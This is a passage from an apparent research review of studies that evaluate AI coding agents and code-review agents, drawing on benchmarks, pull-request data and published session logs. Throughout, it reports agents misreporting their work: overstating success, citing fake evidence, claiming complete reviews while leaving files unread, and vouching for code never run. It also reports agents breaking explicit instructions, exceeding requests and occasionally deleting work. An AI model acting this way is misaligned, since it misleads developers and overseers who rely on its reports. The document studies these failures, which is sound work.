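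The 69.3% applies to mistakes that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Users easily notice when a feature still fails, but they may never question a wrong explanation of why it failed. Overstated success could therefore be a smaller share of all misstatements.

Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of the agent's recorded working time (median 5.6). These figures include repairing the work, so they overstate the extra work caused by the false claim itself. If the agent had truthfully reported that the tables were still missing, more work would still have followed, but the user would have avoided the failed restart.

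### How often a report contains a false claim

Admitted mistakes can't show how common false claims are, so Yang's team also drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where possible. Of the 435 usable reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

The team later tested an automatic checker on 409 of the reports, which contained 2,356 claims that could be checked against the records, or almost six per report. The published results imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. If unfaithful claims were spread at random, about three-quarters of reports with six claims would contain at least one. The actual share is much lower, so unfaithful claims must cluster in certain reports. A reviewer who finds one therefore has good reason to check the other claims in the same report.

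One author labelled these reports and another checked the labels, so the second may have been inclined to agree with the first. The paper gives a kappa for the categories of mistake (0.76 on average) but none for this sample. Unresolved claims are counted as having no error, which lowers the rate. The logs come from developers who chose to publish their sessions, and they leave out private company code. Abandoned sessions may be missing too. The 37.2% is a careful estimate for this sample, but we can't assume it holds for coding agents in general.

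### An automatic checker

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so the team built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the trajectory that led up to it. The four categories of mistake guide the comparison, which excludes anything the user said afterwards.

Two rates describe its performance on unfaithful claims. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, here 90.9%. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it flags, here 87.0%. The F1 score combines them and is low if either is low:

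F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.909 × 0.870 / (0.909 + 0.870) ≈ 0.889

The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.2%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 93.1%. The baseline, the same model given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, had a macro-F1 of 80.4%. The difference is 12.6 points (95% interval 9.7 to 15.5).

Macro-F1 understates the difference a reviewer would see between the two methods. Most claims are faithful, and both methods handle those well, which raises both averages. The baseline's recall on unfaithful claims was only 59.7%, so it missed about two in five, while FaithDetector missed about one in eight. The comparison doesn't show how much the categories themselves contributed, because FaithDetector also had a more structured procedure.

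Some of FaithDetector's errors are disagreements with the annotators about how much evidence a claim needs. One agent reported that installing a project's packages had generated a lock file, which lists their exact versions. The file had been absent before, and the installation succeeded, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it. A team could reasonably prefer the stricter standard before a release and find it tedious in routine work.

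### Descriptions that don't match the code

A much larger study, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026), found a far lower rate of problems. Of the 23,247 pull requests by five agents that it examined, 406 (1.7%) had descriptions that matched the code poorly.

They gave each pull request a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

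The first part measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. The second measures whether files of the kinds it mentions were changed, and the third measures whether its wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counts as a poor match.

This does not contradict the 37.2%, because the two studies measured different things.

| | Yang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
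|---|---|---|
| What they checked | Work reports from sessions | Pull request descriptions |
| Evidence | The trajectory up to the report | The diff |
| What counts as a fault | A single unfaithful claim | A poor match overall |
| Result | 37.2% of 435 | 1.7% of 23,247 |

A description with one false sentence among several true ones can easily stay above the threshold. Gong's team also counted partly matching descriptions as matches when they set the threshold using hand-labelled examples. Comparing a description with a diff also cannot show whether the agent ran a test.

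The 1.7% is uncertain even as a measure of poor matches. On 600 hand-labelled pull requests, the score flagged 54.8% of the mismatched descriptions, and 74.2% of the descriptions it flagged were mismatched. The team picked the 600 to cover the whole range of scores, so these rates can't correct the 1.7%. Another method, which compared the meaning of the text and the code numerically, flagged 60% of all pull requests, and nearly all of its flags on the labelled set were wrong.

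The most common fault was a description of changes that the agent had not made. It accounted for 45.4% of the 432 descriptions that annotators judged to match the actual changes only partly or not at all. Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with low scores and 80.0% of the others, but reviewers may have had reasons other than false descriptions for rejecting the low-scoring ones. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 low-scoring pull requests, and projects accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), so some of these pull requests were probably unfinished. Low scores were still associated with lower acceptance after they controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

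### What a report leaves out

Checking a report's claims one by one doesn't detect misleading omissions. For example, an agent might review half the files and accurately list the problems it found there, without saying that it skipped the rest.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, counted such omissions separately. They asked agents based on 12 models to review every file in a collection, for example in a security audit of a billing service, and to state how they had scoped the review. The files fitted in each model's context window. A program then checked the trajectory for files the agent had never opened. Seeing one line unique to a file counted as opening it, which is a generous standard.

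In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, did not mention the unread files in 27.5%, and admitted to them in 19.6%. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of false claims among the 12 models, at about 10% of its incomplete reviews, but it did not mention the unread files in another 66%. An evaluator who counted only false claims would rank it as the most honest model, even though Claude Opus 5 admitted to unread files far more often.

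The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents missed 58% of them in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32% in runs where they opened every file. They missed more, 77%, in runs where they admitted a gap, but readers of those reports knew that the review was incomplete.

The team designed the five tasks behind these rates to strain an agent's thoroughness, after simpler tasks failed to produce the behaviour reliably, so the rates can't be applied to everyday work. The results still show that a model can fail to disclose a gap in its work on a feasible task, even when nobody presses it to hide anything.

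A score that penalises only false claims would reward an agent for saying less. Yang's team proposes testing any method of scoring reports on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one so hedged that it leaves out real progress. The task score should be the same for all three, and the reporting score should be highest for the faithful one. Nobody has yet shown that training on such a score makes agents more truthful without making them less productive.

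### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark in which a coding agent, the builder, has to create or improve another agent. Wang, Qian and colleagues compared 61 of the builders' final reports with the trajectories, the delivered files and the feedback the builders had received. They did not count a delivered agent's later failure on hidden cases alone against the report, since the builder could not have known about it.

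| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admits partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

If both kinds of report were equally reliable, all nine contradictions would fall in the first row only about 2% of the time. Part of the difference probably arises because a builder that admits failure makes fewer claims that the record could contradict. Zero contradictions in 21 reports is also compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Still, a reviewer with limited time should focus on reports that announce success.

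In four of the nine cases, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Another builder, using Qwen3.6, said its web-research agent was complete and validated, although both practice cases had scored 5 out of 100 one round earlier.

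Agents also used fake evidence to support claims of results or completion in 26% of the failed command-line runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026). That is a share of failed runs, so it can't be compared directly with the 37.2% of all sampled reports.

### Submitting a patch and solving the task

An agent can submit work without solving the task. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models each attempt 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times, using mini-SWE-agent. One model submitted work in every run but resolved the task in only 44% of runs, a result also included in Jarmak's review.

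| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs resolved | Tasks submitted five times, never resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of its runs, five on each of 50 tasks. It failed all five attempts on 19 tasks, so it solved the other 31 (62%) at least once. Jarmak counts 1,750 runs in the study, but 750 of those tested extra instructions to the agent, which did not raise resolve rates.

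Mehta counted submitted patches, not what the agents wrote about them, so the other 56% of GPT-5's runs were not necessarily false reports. An agent can submit a patch with an honest warning that it may not work. Holding back a patch does not show good judgement either. A simple detector of repeated commands flagged every task on which Gemini never submitted anything, so Gemini was probably stuck in a loop on many of them, although Mehta describes it as failing honestly by abstaining.

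Some of the failures may also be due to flaws in the benchmark. When an agent failed a task five times, its five patches tended to be similar. Mehta attributes this to the agent misreading the issue the same way each time, but a hidden test that requires an unstated name, as in the pylint task, would produce the same pattern.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the hidden tests. Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. The right response was to notice that no change was needed, yet all four models submitted one in 60% to 90% of their runs. Jarmak recommends including such tasks in an evaluation and scoring verified solutions separately from submissions.

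## Tests of agents as code reviewers

An agent can also review pull requests. It reads a change that a person or another agent made, looks through the surrounding code and comments on the problems it finds. To test its reviews, an evaluator needs a change with a known problem, the agent's review of that change, and a way to decide whether the review found the problem.

### Recall within the first few comments

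The usual score is recall, the share of known problems that the reviewer finds. Recall alone favors reviewers that post many comments, because each comment is another chance to find a known problem and wrong comments don't lower the score. A reviewer that listed every conceivable fault in every line would score 100%, but developers wouldn't read its reviews.

Evaluators would normally balance recall with precision, the share of comments that are right. But a comment that misses the known problem may point out a real one that nobody has recorded, which makes precision hard to measure. One alternative is to have the reviewer rank its comments and to count only the first k:

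recall@k = tasks where one of the first k comments identifies the known problem / all tasks

The limit k represents how many comments a developer is willing to read. With k = 5, a reviewer that first mentions the bug in its eighth comment gets no credit.

### Three sources of right answers

c-CRAB, a benchmark from March 2026, takes its answers from comments that human reviewers wrote on real pull requests. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe how they turned 234 of these comments into executable tests. One comment concerned python-telegram-bot, a library for building chat bots, and a function that checks whether a keyboard layout is valid. The reviewer noticed that the invalid layout `[1]` would crash the function, so the test passes `[1]` to the function and requires it to return False.

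To grade a review, the evaluator gives it to a separate coding agent, which edits the code in response. The review gets credit, regardless of its wording, if the edited code passes a test. In one case, Codex described a keyboard crash so differently from the human reviewer that its review scored zero on a standard measure of shared phrases, but the edited code passed the test.

Claude Code passed the most tests of the four tools (32.1%), and Codex passed the fewest (20.1%). The "around 40%" in the paper's summary is the share of tests that at least one tool passed (41.5%). On the 184 pull requests, Claude Code wrote 1,336 comments, or about 18 for each test it passed, while Codex wrote 324, or about 7 for each. Two annotators judged 84% of a sample of 92 comments from the four tools to be useful, so Claude Code's extra comments may have been useful too.

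Human reviewers score 100% on c-CRAB, but only because Zhang and colleagues discarded every comment that the coding agent could not act on successfully. Most of the tests are also narrow, because 192 of the 234 inspect the text of the code instead of running it. In one case, a reviewer wanted to replace a field limited to 200 characters with an unlimited `TextField`. Claude Code noticed the limit but suggested raising it to 400, so it failed the test, which checks for `TextField`. That failure is defensible, since a higher limit only postpones the problem, but a different sound solution might have failed too. On the 42 tests that run the code, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent all scored 38.1%.

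CR-Bench-v2 (November 2026) starts from bugs instead of comments. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, took bugs from SWE-bench and traced each one back to the pull request that had introduced it. The agent reviews that earlier pull request, and a judge model labels each comment as a hit on the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise. Besides the share of known bugs found, the benchmark reports how much of the output is worth reading:

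usefulness rate = (hits + valid suggestions) / all comments

The best systems, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the bugs in the 174 tasks. Both reread the code to look for bugs their first review had missed, which added 10 percentage points for GPT-5-mini. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but found only 8.1% of the bugs, so a high usefulness rate does not mean that a reviewer finds many bugs.

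The usefulness rate depends heavily on the judge. Three judge models graded the same comments written by GPT-5-mini and rated 97.5%, 78.5% and 41.7% of them useful. Their instructions were generous, telling them to choose noise only for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful. Expert developers also disagreed often. On 60 comments, pairs of them gave the same label between 48% and 75% of the time. Pereira and colleagues sensibly advise comparing agents only when the same judge has graded them.

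CRBugBench (October 2026) uses bugs that people found and fixed, whether during the review or after the merge. The table compares the three benchmarks.

| | c-CRAB | CR-Bench-v2 | CRBugBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A human reviewer's comment | A bug from SWE-bench | A bug that people found before or after the merge |
| Counts as found if | Code edited to follow the review passes a test | A judge model sees a match (average of three judges) | Most of three judge models see a match in the first five comments |
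| Reviewers tested | Four review tools | Four models without tools, and Gemini Code Assist | Ten models with tools |
| Best single result | 32.1% | 33.7% | 71.9% |

The last row can't be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty or to measure progress between March and October, because the benchmarks differ in what they count and the reviewers differ too. c-CRAB gives no credit for a real bug that the human reviewer failed to mention, and it includes requests about design and documentation that the other two benchmarks leave out.

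With tools, GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of CRBugBench's post-merge bugs within five comments, almost the same as its 33.7% on CR-Bench-v2. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the tasks and harnesses differ, but it suggests that CR-Bench-v2's low scores are due in large part to the older models it tested.

### CRBugBench and its panel of judges

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built to find out whether agents could both write and review code with little human supervision. Its public part has 1,000 tasks from 98 GitHub repositories. In half of these tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge. In the other half, the bug surfaced later, and the team traced it back to the pull request that introduced it. Another 800 tasks come from two very large private repositories at one company.

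The agent receives the change, the pull request's title and description, and the repository as it stood at the time. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It can search the project and run code, but it has restricted internet access and can't see the repository's later history. The team inspected 40 of the bugs and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the available material, so a perfect reviewer might score only about 92%.

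Three models from different companies, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, decide whether a comment matches the known bug, and the majority wins. The researchers use a panel because a single judge can be erratic or favour reviews by models from its own family. On 40 reviews that the researchers labelled themselves, agreement between the panel's verdicts and their labels had a kappa of 0.89. Agreement among the three judges was 0.95, measured with a version of kappa for more than two graders.

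Forty reviews is a small sample, and the people who built the panel did the checking. But the judges' task is fairly easy, since they only decide whether a comment describes a particular bug. In CR-Bench-v2, judges agreed more on bugs found than on usefulness when scoring GPT-5-mini's reviews. The judges' highest and lowest scores were 9 points apart on the share of bugs found and 56 points apart on usefulness.

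Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the pre-merge bugs and 64.2% of the post-merge bugs within five comments, an average of 71.9%. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, averaged 47.7%. The table gives averages over the two halves of the public tasks.

| Reviewer | Comments per review | First comment | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 63% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked to be comprehensive | 4.7 | 40% | 59% | 64% |
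| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 55% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 54% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 47% | 48% |

Opus 5 leads Opus 4.6 by 24 points within five comments but by only about 6 points on the first comment. Much of the improvement comes from Opus 5's longer reviews, since Opus 4.6 rarely wrote five comments. Length doesn't explain the whole lead, though. When the team asked Opus 4.8 for a more comprehensive review, it went from 2.8 to 4.7 comments per review and its score rose by 6 points, but it still scored well below Opus 5. A typical Opus 5 review also contains five comments that are not about the known bug, and CRBugBench doesn't measure how many of those are right.

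A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average. The much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reached 78% of Opus 5's score at 21% of the cost, so it could be better value for small, simple changes.

### Large changes, distant context and company code

Yang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a task affects the odds of finding the bug (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it) when the other features stay the same. A code change that was one standard deviation larger on a logarithmic scale multiplied the odds by 0.59. This would lower a 60% chance of finding the bug to 47%.

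The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when a reviewer could recognise it from the diff alone as when it required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. At that ratio, reviewers who find 60% of the bugs visible in the diff would find about 36% of similar bugs that need wider context. Agents also did worse on pull requests that fix an earlier bug than on those that add a feature. The team suspects that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. These are associations, so some unmeasured difference between the tasks could explain them.

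Results were up to 25.5% lower on the company's code than on the public tasks. Only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, but this difference explained just a fifth of the gap. Unfamiliarity with the company's systems may explain more of it. Models may also have memorized the fixes for some public bugs during training, but not those for the company's private code. A team with a large private codebase shouldn't expect to match the 71.9%.

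Most failures came after the agent had opened the right file. Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in about 8% of steps.

What a change's author had written sometimes misled the models. In a pull request to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the description both said what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved the pull request. Work reports often contain false claims, and this case suggests that a reviewing agent can accept one as readily as a hurried person would.

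### Giving the reviewer the trajectory

When an agent has written the code, a reviewer can also look at how the agent wrote it. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. In one case, an agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects and lets developers register their own conversion functions. While working, the agent wrote that a new feature would still call those functions. The reviewer tested this claim by registering a function that always returns 999. The new feature returned 1, so it had not called the function.

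In the main experiment, three coding agents each attempted 113 tasks, producing 339 implementations with trajectories. Few public projects have both agent trajectories and plenty of human review comments, so the comments used as the right answers are synthetic. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each implementation with the task's reference solution and wrote a total of 882 comments on the problems it identified.

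The team first tried this method on 100 real pull requests, each with an initial version and a version revised after human review. Without seeing the human comments, a model recovered 81% of them from the differences between the two versions. This is encouraging, but the human comments prompted those revisions. In the main experiment, the reference solution is written independently, so some of its differences from the agent's code may be equally good design choices. GPT-5.6 Sol also both wrote the reviews and judged which comments matched, so the scores partly measure the model's consistency with itself.

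The reviewer worked in two harnesses, giving six combinations with the three coding agents. It always had the diff and the repository.

| Added to the diff and repository | Average recall | Typical cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% | $0.36–0.56 |
| Full trajectory | 25.9% | – |
| Full trajectory, consulted after a first look at the code | 27.1% | $0.71–1.06 |
| Full trajectory, with useful evidence picked out first | 27.8% | $0.60–0.91 |
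| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.0% | $0.45–0.60 |
| Map linking claims to evidence | 30.4% | $1.13–2.06 |

The full trajectory helped in only four of the six combinations, perhaps because the reviewers read just a tenth of it. To make the map, the reviewer goes through the trajectory before looking at the code. It lists facts and open questions with the event each came from, and matches every important question to a place in the code and a check. It then runs up to ten checks and makes a separate pass through the code.

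The map helped reviewers match more references with only slightly more comments. Over the six combinations, reviewers with the map wrote 1,994 comments and matched 574 references, while those with only the diff wrote 1,945 and matched 428. However, reviews with the map didn't include every match from the diff-only reviews. In one combination, the review with the map had 58 matches that the diff-only review lacked, but it missed 28 that the diff-only review had found.

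Two other differences may explain part of the gain. The trajectory begins with the user's request, which makes missing features easier to spot, but the diff-only reviewer didn't receive that request. The map also came with a more thorough procedure that cost about three to five times as much. Giving a diff-only reviewer the request and a similar procedure would show how much the trajectory itself contributes.

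The map helped most with serious problems. For comments that explained why an implementation had failed its hidden tests, recall rose from 22.9% to 40.4%. There were only 51 such comments across the three coding agents, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) considers what else a reviewer could learn from a trajectory. It lists eleven things reviewers want to know, seven from an earlier study of human code reviews and four that matter more when an agent wrote the code.

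- **The trajectory answers one directly:** which agent and model made the change, and in response to what request.
- **It partly answers nine.** For example, it can show whether the agent saw the bug occur before editing anything, which alternatives it tried and dropped, and which tests it ran after its last edit.
- **It can't answer one:** whether the review needs someone with specialised expertise.

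A passing test is weaker evidence if the agent wrote it, so Estes and colleagues propose short summaries that separate the project's own tests from the agent's and cite the relevant steps. In the invented login case, such a summary would expose the false claim about the test suite. Estes and colleagues have not yet tested whether these summaries improve reviewers' decisions.

### The argument for ending human code review

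Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that human review is no longer a necessary part of most software development. The paper, a position paper from June 2026 with no new data, makes three claims:

- Agents can serve every purpose of code review (finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team informed) at lower cost.
- Having agents write code and people review it doesn't work. People can't keep up, and they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests.
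- Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, which is now worth more than the extra defects they catch.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code that a named person must legally take responsibility for. Agents would approve the rest, including ordinary features, bug fixes and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

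Much of the evidence for the first claim comes from SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs that have been described to them. Reviewing code is a different job because the agent has to notice bugs nobody has described. On CRBugBench, which tests this, the best agent missed 28% of the known bugs, and agents were weaker on bug fixes, one of the categories that Monperrus would hand over to them. None of the benchmarks measures whether a review spreads knowledge. On c-CRAB, the four tools commented on design, documentation and maintainability much less often than people did.

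Monperrus accepts that agents will miss defects, and proposes having several independent agents review each change and requiring all of them to agree. CRBugBench includes a related test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol merged three reviews by different models. The merged review found 1.2 percentage points more of the pre-merge bugs and 3.8 points more of the post-merge bugs than a single review by Sol, at about 3.5 times the cost. Sol may have dropped some correct findings while merging, but adding reviewers would not catch a bug like the one in Selenium, where every model approved the change.

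Human reviewers also miss bugs, and on this point the results support Monperrus. Half of the public tasks in CRBugBench contain bugs that people let through, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of these. The paper also reports that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%, but the first and last figures follow from the benchmark's design. It counts people as finding every pre-merge bug and no post-merge bugs, so the combined figure is just the average of 100% and 64.2%. A fair comparison would need bugs chosen without regard to who had caught them.

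The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues would let agents work without human review on narrow changes where a mistake does little harm, and Monperrus would keep human review for the most dangerous ones. They disagree about the ordinary changes in between. To decide whether people should review those, a team would need to know how many bugs its own agents miss and how much harm those bugs do.

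### What people do with an agent's review

The 82.1% figure also depends on the assumption that people would find the same bugs after reading an agent's review as they would alone. The CRBugBench paper cites a controlled experiment that casts doubt on this. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years of programming experience. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a GPT-4 review, and a third from a review listing every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatic.

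| Starting point | Planted problems reported (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 100% | 57 minutes |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems, so the developers added few of their own. They mostly examined the lines GPT-4 had flagged, and reported more minor issues but no more serious ones. Neither kind of ready-made review made them significantly more confident. The differences in time were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that even a complete review saved time.

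With only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a real effect. By the published estimates, GPT-4's review might have halved or doubled the odds of reporting a given problem. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, and the results with the complete review suggest that developers would report most of the problems a better reviewer found. But they might still neglect the lines it didn't flag, and those lines contain the bugs that today's agents miss.

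Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before looking at the automatic review. Developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred starting from a model's review to asking the model questions during the review. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

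## Session logs, pull requests and incidents from real use

A benchmark task states what the agent should do, and a mistake harms nobody. Records of real use capture work in which developers often leave something important out of their instructions, notice the gap when they see the agent's first attempt, and correct the agent halfway through. The records also include sessions of dozens of messages and mistakes that can destroy data people need.

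Records from real use are much harder to interpret than a test score. Nobody has written hidden tests for the developer's request, so there is no known right answer. Usually nobody has given the same work to a person or another agent, so there is no comparison group. And since most companies keep their code and logs private, the records come mainly from open-source developers who publish theirs.

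### How much of an agent's code developers keep

Yang and colleagues took the sessions for their check of agents' reports from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in April 2026. *SWE-chat* gathered the sessions from developers who had installed Entire, an open-source logging tool, and chosen to publish their logs. Entire stores each session's trajectory on a separate branch of the project's repository and links it to a commit, so researchers can compare what the agent wrote with what the developer kept.

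The collection grew from 205 repositories in April to 707 in September, when it held almost 18,000 sessions. It is not a representative sample of programmers, since about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code and about 16% came from Entire's own repository.

To trace the agent's code, the team replays its edits in order and labels each line with its origin. This gives two measures:

coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

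code survival rate = agent's lines in the commit / agent's lines present when it finished

If an agent writes 100 lines, overwrites 10 of them itself, and 60 reach the commit, its coding efficiency is 60% and its survival rate is 60/90, or 67%. In the September data, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. The "59%" in the paper's summary is therefore coding efficiency, which counts the agent's own rewrites as waste. Most of the lost code was lines that developers chose not to commit.

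Coding efficiency was only 44.3% in the April release. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of repositories also more than tripled and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the April and September figures describe different groups of users. The September figure also covers only the 47.7% of sessions that the team could match cleanly to commits. If a developer abandons a session and commits nothing, the log never reaches the collection, which makes agents look more efficient than they are.

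A developer can also keep bad code. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's lines reached the commit, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the developer and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have written better code in the first group, or the developers may have checked it less.

A security scan of the commits seems to support the less flattering explanation. It found 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 lines where the agent wrote nearly everything, and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. But the rate for all commits together was 0.13, so the agent-written commits contributed at most about 6% of the lines, and the human commits must have been much larger. The human commits may include generated or copied files, which would dilute their warning rate, so the fourfold difference is weak evidence about the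 code that people write by hand.

### How often users push back

In the Claude Code sessions, users objected to or corrected the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The claim that users push back half the time comes from these figures. Not all of these turns reflect agent errors, because a "correction" includes a user supplying information that the original request lacked. A language model assigned the labels. Success ratings, also assigned by a model, were at least 50 out of 100 for 87.5% of sessions, so many sessions evidently reach a good result after several corrections.

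Little of the work in the logs resembles a benchmark. The most common specific request was to explain existing code (18.2% of prompts), ahead of writing new code (12.1%). Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of turns. A test that supplies complete instructions can't measure whether an agent asks questions when it should.

### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues combined 5,785 sessions from the first SWE-chat release with 14,789 that developers had exported with another tool, SpecStory. The 20,574 sessions came from 1,639 repositories. The median command-line session had five user messages, but one in twenty had about 59 or more.

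The team used a language model to find each episode in which a developer's messages showed that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. A second pass removed nearly half of these because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human annotators judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. The table gives the share of episodes with each form of misalignment, and an episode can have more than one.

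| Form | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Said a feature worked when it still failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke the build |
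| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed a cache for a fault in one file |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Edited code in response to a question |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | Used the wrong path |

Unclear requests explain some of this. In 44.1% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intent, the annotating model traced the mistake to a gap in the request. That explanation doesn't fit episodes where the agent broke an instruction, because the developer had stated the requirement.

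In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost time and trust. Another 8.4% caused easily reversible damage to the code or the system. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo, such as by rewriting a project's history or deleting uncommitted work. These severity labels are rough, because the model's labels matched those of human experts on only 64% of a sample.

Only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution visible in the conversation, and in 91.5% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The method makes a high share like 91.5% almost inevitable, because an episode enters the data only if a developer objects. A mistake that the agent finds and repairs before anyone complains usually isn't counted. Tang and colleagues take the 91.5% as a sign that safety depends on developers' oversight, which may still be true.

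Episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the decline may come from a shift toward command-line sessions, which had far fewer episodes per message than sessions in a code editor (0.051 compared with 0.132). Broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of episodes. The increase for broken instructions holds within both kinds of session, but the increase for misreported work is not statistically significant in either. Because episodes became less frequent overall, a larger share doesn't mean that either problem became more frequent.

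The largest gap in the data is the problems that developers didn't notice or fixed without comment. Misreported work accounts for about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions contain a false report that somebody challenged. Yang and colleagues checked a random sample of reports themselves and found an unfaithful claim in 37.2% of them. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that many false claims go unchallenged. Unnoticed problems could also change the ranking in the table, since a broken instruction is much easier to spot than a subtle fault in the code.

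### Which pull requests projects accept

Pull requests on GitHub are easier to collect than sessions because every one is public and ends in a visible decision. Most of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) analyzed the AIDev pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars. The merge rates below are calculated from the paper's published counts.

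| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Reverted within 90 days of the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 12.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76.4% | 11.5% |

Four of the five agents had a lower merge rate than people. This fits the earlier research that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises, in which popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. Claude Code's pull requests also did worse than those people wrote, even when both came from the same developers and projects.

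The ranking of agents is much less certain. Claude Code comes third among the agents here, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) gives it the highest acceptance rate of the agents it covers. Another study found that projects merged 83.8% of 567 Claude Code pull requests. Developers choose which agent to use and which tasks to give it. Some may also check the agent's work privately and open a pull request only once they are satisfied, which would raise the merge rate even if the agent were no better.

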